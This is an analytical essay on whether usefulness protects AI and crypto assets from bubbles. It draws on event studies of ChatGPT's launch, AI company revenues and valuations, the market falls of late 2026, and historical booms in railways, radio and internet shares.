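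In *AI Rebrands*, Farran (2026) counted at least 28 American-listed companies that had rebranded or shifted towards AI since 2023. At their peaks they were worth $8.7 billion more than in the week before the change, a rise of 106%, and they have since lost more than half of that gain. These figures exaggerate the effect, because volatile shares nearly always show a gain when measured up to their peak and a loss when measured from it. Farran also doesn't subtract the general rise in the stock market, as an event study would.

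Even so, a company could raise its share price by announcing a move into AI, much as others had with blockchain. The usefulness of chatbots did not prevent this, and may have made the announcements more believable. The evidence is too uneven to show whether the AI gains faded more slowly than the blockchain gains.

### Two reactions to ChatGPT

The launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 let researchers compare a name effect with a reaction to use. The launch affected two groups of assets that had no stake in OpenAI.

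In *The Influence of ChatGPT on Artificial Intelligence Related Crypto Assets* (2023), Saggu and Ante studied 16 tokens that the data site CoinGecko labelled as AI. None had a direct connection to ChatGPT. They included Fetch.ai, which supports software agents, and Numeraire, which belongs to a hedge fund that buys in AI predictions. Saggu and Ante compared them with a mix of other coins, weighted to match how the AI tokens had moved before ChatGPT's launch. The AI tokens did 10.7% to 15.6% better than this mix in the month after the launch, and 35.5% to 41.3% better over two months. A broader group of 86 tokens tagged "AI and Big Data" gained much less.

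In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) examined which companies' staff did work that a chatbot could speed up. They used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT, or software built on it, could help with each of 19,265 job tasks from a government database. In an earlier version, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang counted a task if these tools could at least halve the time it took without lowering quality. They then used online career profiles to work out how many people did each job at each American listed company.

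The researchers ranked the companies by exposure and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. For two weeks after the launch, shares in the top fifth returned 0.44 percentage points a day more than shares in the bottom fifth, or almost 5 percentage points over 11 trading days.

| | AI-themed tokens | Shares of exposed companies |
|---|---|---|
| Link to ChatGPT | The label "AI" | Staff whose work it could speed up |
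| Gain over the comparison group | 10.7–15.6% in one month, 35.5–41.3% in two | Almost 5% in two weeks |
| What the gain went with | Google searches for AI and ChatGPT | Higher profit forecasts, higher profits and fewer job adverts for exposed work |
| Later path | The gap was still widening after two months | No reversal, and a gap of over 9% by the end of March 2023 |

Investors seem to have valued the tokens for their name. Before the launch, Google searches for AI had no significant relationship with the tokens' returns. Afterwards, the 16 tokens tended to rise when searches did, while ordinary coins did not. Financial newswires mattered much less, which suggests to Saggu and Ante that small investors did most of the buying.

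More charitably, ChatGPT might have persuaded investors that demand for AI computing and data would grow, and some tokens are used to buy these. On the Render network, for example, people use tokens to rent graphics chips. But Mafrur (2025), in *AI-Based Crypto Tokens*, found that many such projects copy ordinary AI services and add a token for payments and voting. Of the ten tokens compared, only Cortex ran its AI on the blockchain itself. A customer who wanted AI in 2022 could use ChatGPT without buying a token.

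The size of the token gain is also less certain than the main figures imply. When Saggu and Ante used a simpler method that gave all the comparison coins equal weight, the one-month gain was 8.5% and could have been due to chance, though the two-month gain was still 32%. The gain disappeared when they adjusted this simpler estimate for each token's market value. But that adjustment may go too far, because market value rises with price, so controlling for it can remove the effect they were trying to measure.

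The share price evidence is a better example of investors pricing usefulness. A chatbot that halves the time for a task can cut a company's wage bill even if no other company uses one. The gain in share prices remained when Eisfeldt and colleagues left out the technology sector, and when they compared companies within the same industry. It was larger when AI could do the core tasks of a job and not just its side tasks. Companies with more data of their own also gained more, perhaps because new rivals would find it harder to compete away the savings.

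Unlike most of the studies here, this one also checks the investors' bet against later results, which were consistent with it. Exposed companies advertised fewer of the jobs that AI could do, analysts raised their profit forecasts, and profits rose. These findings are in slight tension with the Danish records, which showed no effect of chatbots on pay or hours, but a company can stop hiring well before it cuts anyone's hours.

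The weak point of the study by Eisfeldt and colleagues is its timing. ChatGPT came out on the same day that Jerome Powell, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, hinted at slower interest rate rises, and American shares jumped about 3%. Companies with many office workers may gain more from lower rates than companies with many drivers and cooks. The study adjusted for the market and several other common influences on share prices, which should remove some of this effect but perhaps not all of it. Also, few investors can have worked out ChatGPT's consequences in its first two weeks, when it was a novelty with a few million users.

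### Looking for the effect elsewhere

One date is not enough to settle this, so other events are useful. In spring 2023 Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT. Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that Italian companies more exposed to generative AI did worse during the ban than less exposed ones. Powell's speech can't explain that difference, and the ban did not make AI less fashionable. This was a small episode in a small market, but it is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a useful tool is taken away.

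*A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (2024) cites a result that is harder to reconcile with these findings. Blomkvist, Qiu and Zhao found negative returns in industries where machines could easily take over the work. An early draft by Eisfeldt and colleagues may explain part of the conflict. Finance shares fell as a group after the launch, but within finance, more exposed companies outperformed less exposed ones. Investors may have expected AI to help some banks at the expense of others, and newcomers at the expense of existing banks, since even a very useful technology can reduce the value of companies that have to compete with it.

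The review also cites a study by Pietrzak, who found that shares hardly reacted when companies mentioned ChatGPT in official filings. Some companies did gain from AI news, such as BuzzFeed, whose shares rose 120% in January 2023 on plans to use OpenAI's technology for its articles.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 releases of major AI models between 2024 and 2026. It ranks companies by "AI beta", a measure of how their shares had moved with AI consumption over the previous 13 weeks. Companies with high betas outperformed those with low betas around the releases, which makes it less likely that the reaction to ChatGPT was a chance result from one fortnight. But a share that rises with enthusiasm for AI would also have a high beta, so the ranking separates use from enthusiasm less well than a list of job tasks does.

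Investors can also badly misjudge usefulness when they try to price it. Brown describes how Algorhythm, a former seller of karaoke machines, announced AI software for the freight business. Shares in the American freight companies CH Robinson, Landstar and RXO fell by 15% to 25%. By the end of April 2026 no product had shipped, and Algorhythm's own shares had returned to their level from when it sold karaoke machines. The investors who sold freight shares had a sensible theory about how useful AI would affect those companies, but they applied it to software that nobody had tried.

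## Revenue, spending and valuations: company accounts and market prices

The biggest AI and crypto businesses have revenue, or at least fees, so it is possible to see who pays them, what for, and how much future profit is built into their market prices. The investors who sold freight shares had no sales figures to test their theory against.

### Who pays, and for what

Market values in the table are from 3 or 4 December 2026 unless it gives another date.

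| | Market value | Yearly revenue or fees | Profit or loss | Who pays, and for what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | About $1 trillion | $0.9 billion in fees (2024) | None, as there is no company | People sending bitcoins, to have transfers recorded |
| Ether | About $150 billion | $2.5 billion in fees (2024) | None, as there is no company | Users, to have transfers recorded and programs run |
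| Tether (stablecoin issuer) | No public price | Mostly interest on its reserves | Profit of over $10 billion (2025) | Mostly the US government, as interest on its debt |
| Coinbase (exchange) | About $60 billion (end of 2025) | $7.2 billion (2025) | Profit of $1.3 billion (2025) | Mostly traders, in fees for buying and selling |
| Nvidia | Under $3.7 trillion (25 November) | $216 billion (year to January 2026) | Profit of $120 billion | Cloud companies and AI developers, for chips |
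| Anthropic | $1.58 trillion | Over $30 billion annualised (April 2026) | Loss of $42 billion (2025) | Businesses and subscribers, for the use of Claude |
| OpenAI | No public price | About $50 billion annualised (November 2026) | Adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (third quarter of 2026) | Subscribers and businesses, for ChatGPT and other products |

Some of these values, including ether's, are rough. International Business Times' *The Bitcoin Crash Is Showing No Signs Of Abating* (2026) puts ether at its lowest price since the end of 2022, when it cost about $1,200, and roughly 121 million ether exist. Coinbase's value dates from before bitcoin's fall in 2026, so it is probably too high.

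The revenue figures for the two AI developers are not directly comparable either. Annualised revenue overstates what a growing company earned over the past year. If monthly revenue starts the year at $1 billion and grows 10% a month, the company earns about $21 billion over the year, but its annualised revenue in December is $34 billion. Companies also differ in how they count sales through partners. Axios reported in October 2026 that an earlier figure of $70 billion for OpenAI had included such sales in full, as Anthropic's figures do. Without that adjustment, the figure was $20 billion lower, although customers were paying the same amount.

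*Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025 while its revenue grew twelvefold. Much of that loss was probably an accounting charge and not money spent on chips and staff, because by the end of that year the company had raised less than $42 billion from investors in its entire history. Such charges can arise when a company's value jumps and it has to revalue securities it issued earlier.

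### Why fees are not a dividend

When someone pays a fee to send bitcoins, the money goes to the miner who adds the block. People who only hold bitcoins receive none of it, and have to pay a fee to spend them. Holding a coin is therefore different from owning a share in a company that earns the fees as revenue. Higher sales normally make a share more attractive, but in the pricing model of Biais and colleagues, higher fees make a coin less attractive.

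Miners also receive about 164,000 new coins a year, worth around $8.3 billion at the price on 4 December. If miners sell them all, buyers have to put in that much new money each year. Shareholders of a profitable company can, as a group, take money out of it, but bitcoin's holders as a group have to keep paying for the computers that run the network. The cost is modest, at about 0.8% of bitcoin's market value a year.

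Ether arguably resembles a share more closely. Since 2021 Ethereum's software has destroyed most of each fee. This leaves fewer coins, which benefits all holders much as a share buyback benefits shareholders. Holders can also earn new coins and part of the fees by locking up their coins to help run the network. If the software destroyed all $2.5 billion of a year's fees, it would remove coins worth about 1.7% of ether's market value, before counting newly issued coins.

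However, changes that help Ethereum's users can hurt its holders. An upgrade in March 2024 made the networks built on top of Ethereum much cheaper to use, which left the software with fewer fees to destroy. AI companies have the same problem capturing value when competition forces them to cut prices, except that coin holders have no legal claim on whatever value remains.

### Profiting from other people's trades

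An exchange earns real income, but that income depends on people trading. Suppose traders sell the same coin to one another 20 times, always for $1,000, and pay the exchange $10 for each trade. The exchange earns $200, and the traders together lose $200.

Coinbase's annual reports show how closely this business follows the booms.

| Year | Revenue from trading fees | Net profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
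| 2021 | $6.8 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 2022 | $2.4 billion | −$2.6 billion |
| 2023 | $1.5 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $4.0 billion | $2.6 billion |

Fees fell by more than three quarters between 2021 and 2023. The proportion of Americans who paid for things with cryptocurrency barely changed in those years, so payments cannot explain the drop. A share in Coinbase has a fundamental value in the ordinary sense, because the company earns money that it could pay out, but that value depends largely on how much people are expected to speculate.

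Tether earns money by keeping the interest on its reserves. Someone who holds $1,000 of Tether for a year when short-term rates are 4% gives up about $40. A saver in Argentina may consider that a fair price to avoid holding pesos, and a trader may consider it fair for keeping money ready on an exchange. Tether's profit shows that people are willing to pay to hold digital dollars, but not which of these purposes matters more.

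### What a trillion dollars assumes

Nobody can determine a young company's fundamental value from its accounts, but one can work backwards from its price. Suppose investors pay $1 trillion for a company that will pay them nothing for ten years, and they want a return of 10% a year.

1. After ten years, their stake has to be worth $1 trillion × 1.10¹⁰, or about $2.59 trillion.
2. From then on, assume the company pays out all its profit, which grows by 4% a year. The stake is then worth the next year's profit divided by 0.10 − 0.04.
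3. That profit therefore has to be 6% of $2.59 trillion, which is about $156 billion.

This is more than Nvidia earned in the year to January 2026. Inflation makes it less daunting, since at 2.5% a year, $156 billion in ten years would buy what about $122 billion buys now. The answer is also very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Required return | 3% growth after year ten | 4% growth | 5% growth |
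|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $108 billion | $86 billion | $65 billion |
| 10% | $182 billion | $156 billion | $130 billion |
| 12% | $280 billion | $248 billion | $217 billion |

To justify its value of $1.58 trillion on 3 December, Anthropic would need about $246 billion of yearly profit on the middle assumptions. The real figure is probably higher, because staff and earlier investors may hold rights to shares that don't exist yet. Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) included such shares when it put the company's value at over $2 trillion at a share price of $111.50. On the same basis, the price on 3 December implied a value of nearly $2.2 trillion, which would require almost $340 billion of yearly profit.

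These profits are possible, but if the company kept 2.2% of the benefits it created, the share Nordhaus estimated for innovators in the American economy, an annual profit of $156 billion would require about $7 trillion of benefits a year. An investor who pays $1 trillion is betting that AI will be enormously useful, that the company will keep far more than the usual share of the benefits, or some combination of the two.

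In the same exercise for bitcoin, an investor who wants 10% a year and gets no benefit from using the coin needs its price to rise from $50,330 to about $130,500 in ten years, slightly above the 2025 record. Bitcoin earns no profit that could repay the purchase price, so someone who buys at $130,500 on the same terms needs a price of about $339,000 ten years later. A holder who benefits from using bitcoin can accept a smaller rise.

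### Revenue against spending

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal fourth-quarter target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). In the third quarter, it had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in November. It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Adjusted losses usually leave out some costs, such as paying staff in shares.

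A developer can make a loss even if each customer pays more than they cost to serve, because it also spends heavily on training the next model. It could in principle stop that spending, but customers can easily switch to a rival with a better model, so it might not keep its revenue for long.

In January and February 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, which build data centres, announced plans that together implied about $500 billion of capital expenditure for the year, ten times OpenAI's annualised revenue in November. Not all of this spending is for selling AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses and Meta uses AI chips to choose which adverts people see. All three have large profits from other businesses, so they can survive a bad investment better than a company that has borrowed to build.

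Oracle is in a weaker position. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy around $300 billion of computing from it over about five years. That averages about $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's annualised revenue. Oracle has borrowed heavily to build the data centres, and its shares fell to their lowest price in more than three years on news that OpenAI had missed its target.

### Suppliers who finance their customers

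Some of the money that technology companies invest in AI developers returns to them as revenue. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest a combined total of up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips.

Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue and $7 billion of profit. In cash terms, it has got its $10 billion back and spent $3 billion making chips, in return for shares in the developer. This is a good investment if the developer thrives, but if the developer fails, the chip maker is $3 billion poorer despite having reported a profit.

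Sales that a supplier funds by giving money to the customer are weak evidence that AI is useful, because the customer did not have to raise that money elsewhere. But Anthropic promised to spend at least twice what it was to receive from the two suppliers, so at least half of that spending has to be funded by its own customers or other investors.

Circular deals also make it easy to count the same demand more than once. If a customer pays a chatbot company $20, and the company pays $15 of that to a cloud provider, which pays $9 to Nvidia, the three companies' combined revenue is $44, even though the customer paid only $20.

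### How long a chip lasts

Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it, a practice called depreciation. If $100 billion of chips last six years, the annual expense is $16.7 billion. If better chips make them obsolete after three, the annual expense is $33.3 billion, and profits that looked healthy may disappear. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half.

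Warren and Gildea (2026) give the most encouraging estimate of the sector's finances in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, an article for the newsletter Exponential View. They estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres in service, and contrast this with past busts, in which companies built before they had paying customers.

If the yearly cost is $100, revenue is $143. Suppose $60 of that cost is for chips that the estimate assumes will last five years. If they last only three, the yearly chip cost rises to $100 and the total to $140, which revenue barely covers. The $60 is only illustrative, but the example shows that a comfortable margin can depend on a guess about how long chips last.

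Infrastructure revenue also presumably includes what AI developers pay for computing. Since OpenAI spends more than twice what it earns, its investors fund some of those payments, which could stop if investors were no longer willing to fund the company. The estimate is good evidence that somebody is using and paying for the data centres, but weaker evidence that AI users pay enough to support them.

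Covering the cost of data centres still under construction will be harder. Warren and Gildea calculate that revenue would have to grow by 64% a year for two years, to about 2.7 times its current level, to cover those that companies have committed to for that period. They add that companies can still cancel chip orders. OpenAI's revenue was flat in October and November, far short of that growth rate, although some of its customers may have gone to competitors.

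### The sceptics' case

Ed Zitron, a technology writer and prominent critic of the AI boom, estimated in *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble* (2025) that a handful of large technology companies would spend over $560 billion on AI across 2024 and 2025 and earn about $35 billion in AI revenue. He also argued that AI developers were losing huge amounts of money, that Nvidia was the main company making a profit, and that much of the stock market depended on a few customers continuing to buy Nvidia's chips.

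Comparing $560 billion of spending with $35 billion of revenue exaggerates the gap, because most of the equipment will last several years. Spread over five years, the spending comes to $112 billion a year, plus electricity and staff, which is still more than three times the revenue Zitron counted. Revenue has since grown so much that OpenAI's annualised revenue alone now exceeds his figure for the whole group.

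Zitron's argument about losses has held up better. More than a year later, OpenAI's revenue had grown, but it was still spending over two dollars for each dollar it took in. Zitron also doubts that the products are very useful, but the accounts don't establish that. A company can lose money on something its customers value highly because it charges them too little, as with chatbots that most people use for free.

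### The falls of 2025 and 2026

Bitcoin began falling before AI shares did, after reaching a record $126,080 in October 2025. By 4 December 2026 it was down roughly 40% for the year, according to *Bitcoin buckles as AI rattles encryption* (Mawson, 2026). It must therefore have started 2026 at around $84,000, already a third below its record. AI shares were still climbing for much of this time, and Nvidia reached a record value of about $5.7 trillion around the start of October 2026, almost a year after bitcoin's peak.

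AI shares fell sharply on 5 November. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% that day and closed 11.9% below its October record. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia fell 9.3% and its rival AMD 17.3%. Later that month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left because of a scandal. When the company reinstated him on 23 November, its shares rose by nearly 30%.

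Anthropic set a listing price of $83 a share on 18 November, and trading opened at $111.50 the next day. The shares soon fell to about $97, lost another 13% in the next session, and closed below $83 for the first time on 24 November.

News reports often mix prices from during the day with closing prices, which can be very different. On 25 November, *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, had fallen more than 4%. *Stocks sink as Jensen Huang sugar high fades* (Bomey, 2026) reported that it closed down only 0.6%. The index was then close to a bear market, which usually means a fall of 20% from a peak.

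| Date (2026) | Asset | At the close | During the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | Nasdaq Composite | 24,315, down 5.5% | |
| 19 November | Anthropic | | Opened at $111.50 |
| 24 November | Anthropic | $81.91 | Low of $75.61 |
| 25 November | Nasdaq 100 | Down 0.6% | Down as much as 4.7% |
| 3 December | Anthropic | $121.04 | |
| 3 December | Bitcoin | Trades around the clock | Low of $50,926 |
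| 4 December | Anthropic | | High of $124.08 |
| 4 December | Nasdaq Composite | 24,187, down 2.4% | |
| 4 December | Bitcoin | Trades around the clock | $50,330 |

Bitcoin's sharpest drop came in December. It had fallen below $60,000 by 2 December, when Belov (2026) reported in *Bitcoin's Four-Year Cycle* that it was 53% below its record and that investors had withdrawn $6.2 billion from bitcoin funds. That day the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged a quick move to stronger encryption, citing discoveries by AI laboratories. Bitcoin fell as low as $50,926 the next day, and exchanges closed out more than $2.2 billion of customers' crypto bets in 24 hours, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026). Exchanges do this when traders who have borrowed can no longer cover their losses.

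Bitcoin may not have been in danger. Tangermann (2026), in *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse*, quotes Coinbase's statement that Anthropic's research "does not break Bitcoin or Ethereum". Coinbase profits from crypto trading and so has an incentive to reassure people, but the agencies also said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Even so, a small increase in the chance that thieves could one day forge payments is a good reason to pay less for a coin.

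### Anthropic's recovery

Anthropic's shares then rose by nearly 50% in six trading days from their lowest close, reaching $121.04 on 3 December, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). That added about half a trillion dollars to the company's value. 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨 盘中创上市新高* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose again on 4 December, while most AI shares were falling, and reached a new high during the day.

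Claude is very unlikely to have become 50% more useful in six trading days, so most of the change must have come from investors' expectations or from the way the shares trade. Only about 9% of Anthropic's shares are on the market, roughly 1.1 billion that it sold at $83 each for a total of $93.5 billion. Reuters cites an estimate that index funds could buy up to 30% of those shares by the end of the year. Nasdaq did not announce that Anthropic would join its main index until after trading ended on 3 December, so the announcement did not directly cause the rally. But the index's rules were public, and traders could buy early in the hope of selling to the funds.

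Harrison and Kreps expected overpricing under similar conditions, when investors disagree widely and pessimists can borrow few shares. A better test will come on 15 December, when early holders can start to sell up to about 303 million more shares (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100*). That could increase the number on the market by about a quarter. If a shortage of shares has been holding up the price, the price should fall around then, even without bad news about the business.

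Cathie Wood, whose company ARK Invest backs both bitcoin and AI, bought $90.8 million of Anthropic shares during the early fall in their price and said, "We're climbing a wall of worry" (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*).

### Why falling together proves little

By early December, bitcoin and many AI shares were well below their peaks. Several other things were happening at once, so these declines alone do not show that both were the same sort of bubble.

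Interest rates can move the prices of unlike assets in the same direction. In the reverse valuation above, raising the required return from 10% to 11% cuts the value of the $1 trillion company by 22%, to about $783 billion, even though its future profits stay the same. A company that pays the same dividend every year would lose only 9%. AI developers' valuations are sensitive to rates because their profits are so far in the future. Higher rates also affect coins that pay nothing, because holders give up more interest they could earn elsewhere. American inflation was 3.8% in October, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates in December.

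Rates may have kept prices under pressure over several weeks, but they do not explain the selling on the two worst days, 5 November and 4 December. The yield on ten-year US government debt fell on both days as investors moved into safer assets.

A popular explanation for the fall of 5 November is that voters supported limits on data centres in the elections of 3 November, but the Dow Jones index rose 3% on 4 November. Investors may have needed a day to absorb dozens of local results, or they may have sold for other reasons and journalists attributed the fall to the elections afterwards.

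The Nvidia scandal is a clearer case of news that had little to do with AI's usefulness. Bomey reports that the company lost nearly $1 trillion of market value after the scandal began. Investors worried about who would run the company and whether its chips had been sold to buyers barred by US law. The second concern could reduce future sales, but neither was evidence that chatbots had stopped helping people.

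On 4 December, Bitcoin's owners feared that AI had become powerful enough to threaten encryption, while investors in AI shares feared that OpenAI's ChatGPT sales were too low. AMD fell 8.0% and Broadcom 7.8%, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026), which cites OpenAI's shortfall and new pressure on Nvidia as causes.

OpenAI's shortfall somewhat supports the claim that investors respond to measured use. After disappointing figures about paying customers, they sold shares in the companies that depend on those customers. Anthropic's rise on the same day also fits the claim, if investors thought OpenAI's customers were moving to Anthropic. But investors reacted to revenue rather than use, and a company can add free users without earning more from them. Nvidia was also expected to miss a deadline for filing its accounts that day, so OpenAI's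 figures cannot explain the whole fall in share prices.

### Bitcoin miners that became AI landlords

Some companies now operate in both markets, which is another reason cryptocurrency and AI shares can fall together. Bitcoin miners own large sites with cheap electricity, cooling and a connection to the power grid. New connections can take years to arrange, so AI companies will pay well for existing ones.

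The reward for adding a block to Bitcoin's ledger halves about every four years, most recently in April 2024. A year's new coins were worth about $21 billion to miners at bitcoin's record price, but $8.3 billion at the price on 4 December. An AI customer, by contrast, may sign a contract to make fixed dollar payments for five or even fifteen years. CoreWeave, now one of the largest companies renting out AI computing, started as an ether miner.

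Bitcoin mining machines cannot be used for AI work because their chips can do only one kind of calculation. In November 2025 the miner IREN signed a five-year contract worth about $9.7 billion with Microsoft, and agreed to buy about $5.8 billion of AI equipment to fulfil it. The contract works out to about $1.9 billion of revenue a year. If the equipment lasts exactly as long as the contract, it costs about $1.2 billion a year, not counting electricity and interest.

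These conversions show that AI companies will outbid bitcoin miners for the same electricity, at least for now, but not that AI benefits users more, because a tenant can pay the rent with its investors' money. A miner that converts a site depends less on the price of bitcoin, but if its tenant cancels or fails, it may still owe the money it borrowed for chips that lose value every year.

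## Earlier technology booms: the historical record

It is too early to know whether AI's investors will get their money back, but the results of earlier technology booms are known. Railways, radio and the internet all proved useful, yet many people who bought shares in them lost most of their money, which suggests that usefulness does not keep asset prices near fundamental value. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks a technology can be both important and overpriced. In an August 2025 interview, he said that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, but also that nothing more important had happened for a very long time, according to Fortune (2025).

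### How often booms end in busts

William Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms in which companies had to build something physical. Warren and Gildea report that three in four of these booms ended in a bust. In the median bust, share prices fell 58% within three years of their peak, about as much as bitcoin has fallen since October 2025. The busts include American nuclear power in the 1970s and British bicycle makers in the 1890s. A bicycle is useful to its owner even if nobody else has one, but that did not prevent the bicycle bust.

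As in past busts, investors can buy shares in companies that do little besides AI, and outsiders, many of them lenders, are paying for much of the construction. Companies in those busts built before they had paying customers, whereas Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue already covers the yearly cost of the AI data centres in service.

Their article gives no threshold for a boom or a bust, and the results depend on both. The median bust, a fall of 58%, would be just past a threshold of 50% but far past one of 20%. The three-in-four figure applies only to technologies that had already had a building boom. Across the 800 technologies, there were about 150 busts, a rate of 19%.

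*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018), by Alina Sorescu, Sorin Sorescu and two co-authors, covers 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. According to Wealth Professional's *Study of 175 years of data reveals insights*, the researchers found bubbles in about 73% of them, with larger bubbles around the better-known innovations. The figure is close to Gildea's, but the agreement may be a coincidence because his is a share of booms rather than of all innovations studied.

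The Sorescus and their co-authors define a bubble as a rapid rise in share prices followed by a fall, so nobody can identify one until prices have fallen. Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You avoided this problem in 2019 by choosing cases based on the rise alone. They found 40 occasions since the 1920s when shares in an American industry had at least doubled within two years. In 21 of them, prices fell by 40% or more within the next two years. This roughly even split fits Greenwood's view, as described in Briefly's *Are we in an AI bubble?*, that investors often have good reason to be excited.

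The Sorescus' list of major innovations also leaves out technologies that came to nothing, so it can't show whether useless technologies have bubbles more often than useful ones. But it is enough to refute the claim that usefulness prevents bubbles, because it can show that useful technologies often have them.

### Four conditions for a bubble

Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, two business school professors, set out to explain why some technologies have bubbles and others don't. As Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), explain, studying only the bubbles would be like recommending a diet for racehorses after looking only at what the winners ate. They examined 58 major innovations from between 1850 and 1970, then tried their theory on 30 more recent ones. They concluded that four things make a bubble more likely:

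- Investors are uncertain how companies will make money from the technology, and which companies will.
- Investors can buy "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend on that one technology.
- A compelling story leads many people to expect the same future. Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic in 1927 had this effect, and 127 airline and aircraft companies sold shares to the public after it.
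- Many of the buyers are new to investing.

The list does not include usefulness. Insulin saved the lives of children with diabetes, yet Goldfarb and Kirsch found no speculation in it. One likely reason is that investors had no pure play, meaning a publicly traded company whose fortunes depended on insulin. The University of Toronto held the patents, and the main American manufacturer, Eli Lilly, did not sell shares to the public until 1952.

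Radio had a large boom. Goldfarb and Kirsch report that shares in the Radio Corporation of America cost $43 in January 1926, $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. Much of that 97% fall was due to the Great Depression, in which American shares overall lost nearly 90%. Telephone shares had a milder boom and bust. American Bell's share price halved between March 1883 and the summer of 1884. A radio is useful without other listeners as long as somebody is broadcasting, so if a lack of stand-alone usefulness were the main cause of speculation, the telephone, which needs other users, should have had the bigger boom.

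Cleveland, Ohio, and London offer the clearest comparison because both bought the same product. Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland with electric arc lamps in 1879. Wealthy local businessmen bought shares in his company and mostly kept them, partly because they had nowhere to trade them. In London, the stock exchange listed small companies and gave buyers two weeks to pay, so people could buy shares they couldn't afford and sell them before payment was due. Shares in Brush's British counterpart boomed in early 1882, but the company lost £600,000 of its market value in three days of trading that May. The lamps worked equally well in both cities. Two cities are a small sample, but they support the idea that investors' behaviour depends partly on what they can buy.

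This theory is partly circular. Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a bubble only if it came with an influx of novices and an identifiable story, so two of their four predictors are part of the definition. They also stress that the conditions only make a bubble more or less likely, and their book discusses technologies that met the conditions and never had a bubble.

### Crypto and AI on the same scale

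The book came out before ChatGPT, but its four conditions are easy to apply to both booms.

| Condition | Crypto | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about profits | High. Investors have no agreed way to value a coin. | High. Chip makers, cloud companies, model developers or their customers could end up with most of the gains. |
| Pure plays | High from the start. A token has no other line of business. | Medium until 2025, when Nvidia was the nearest thing to one. High since Zhipu AI and Anthropic listed in 2026. |
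| A compelling story | High. Supporters describe bitcoin as digital gold and treat rising prices as proof of adoption. | High. ChatGPT gave hundreds of millions of people the same demonstration. |
| Novice investors | High. Phone apps brought in millions of people, most of them after large price rises. | Medium. Venture funds and large technology companies supplied most of the early money, but many households own AI shares through index funds and pensions. |

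Crypto had met all four conditions by 2017, and AI is only now coming close. This difference could explain, without reference to how useful either technology is, why small investors speculated so much more in crypto.

Usefulness may even help attract novices, since people like to invest in things they enjoy using. In Smith Brain Trust's *Stop Investing in What You Know* (2019), Goldfarb warns that useful and profitable are "two very different things." He gives the example of 1990s investors who saw that websites for sending electronic invitations were handy and put millions of dollars into them. All lost money because the sites had no good way to charge. Chatbots have more than a billion users, so shares in any chatbot company will have many potential buyers who already like the product.

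### British railways in the 1840s

A British railway company needed an Act of Parliament before it could build a line, but people could trade its shares long before the Act passed. A buyer might put down £2 on a £20 share and promise to pay the other £18 when the company asked for it. If other investors thought the fully paid share would be worth £22, the buyer could sell the partly paid share for £4, double the deposit. If they thought the fully paid share would be worth only £18, the partly paid share was worth nothing, and the buyer still owed £18.

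Railway shares roughly doubled between early 1843 and August 1845, then lost about two thirds of their value by 1850, according to the economic historians Gareth Campbell and John Turner. Companies kept demanding the unpaid instalments on their shares as prices fell, and by 1847 railway construction took up about 7% of national income. Many of the new lines competed for the same passengers, so dividends fell. Campbell and Turner dispute the popular view that naive investors were to blame, which counts against the theory that novices make bubbles more likely.

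Passengers and businesses benefited much more from the railways than shareholders did. Gary Hawke estimated in 1970 that moving the same people and goods around England and Wales without railways in 1865 would have cost an extra 7% to 11% of national income, depending on the value placed on passengers' comfort.

Companies built about two-thirds of the railway lines that Parliament approved between 1844 and 1846. These lines covered around 6,200 miles, more than half the length of Britain's present network. Iron rails on busy routes wore out within a few years, but the tunnels, bridges and cuttings lasted much longer, and trains still use many of them.

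### Internet and telecoms shares around 2000

The Nasdaq Composite index closed at 1,005 on 9 August 1995, the day the browser company Netscape listed. It peaked at 5,132 in March 2000 and fell to 1,185 by September 2002. Goldfarb and Kirsch put the loss at $4.4 trillion. An index of 400 internet companies rose tenfold from the end of 1997 and then lost 80% in nine months. After that fall, $100 invested at the end of 1997 would have been worth $200, while $100 invested at the peak would have been worth $20.

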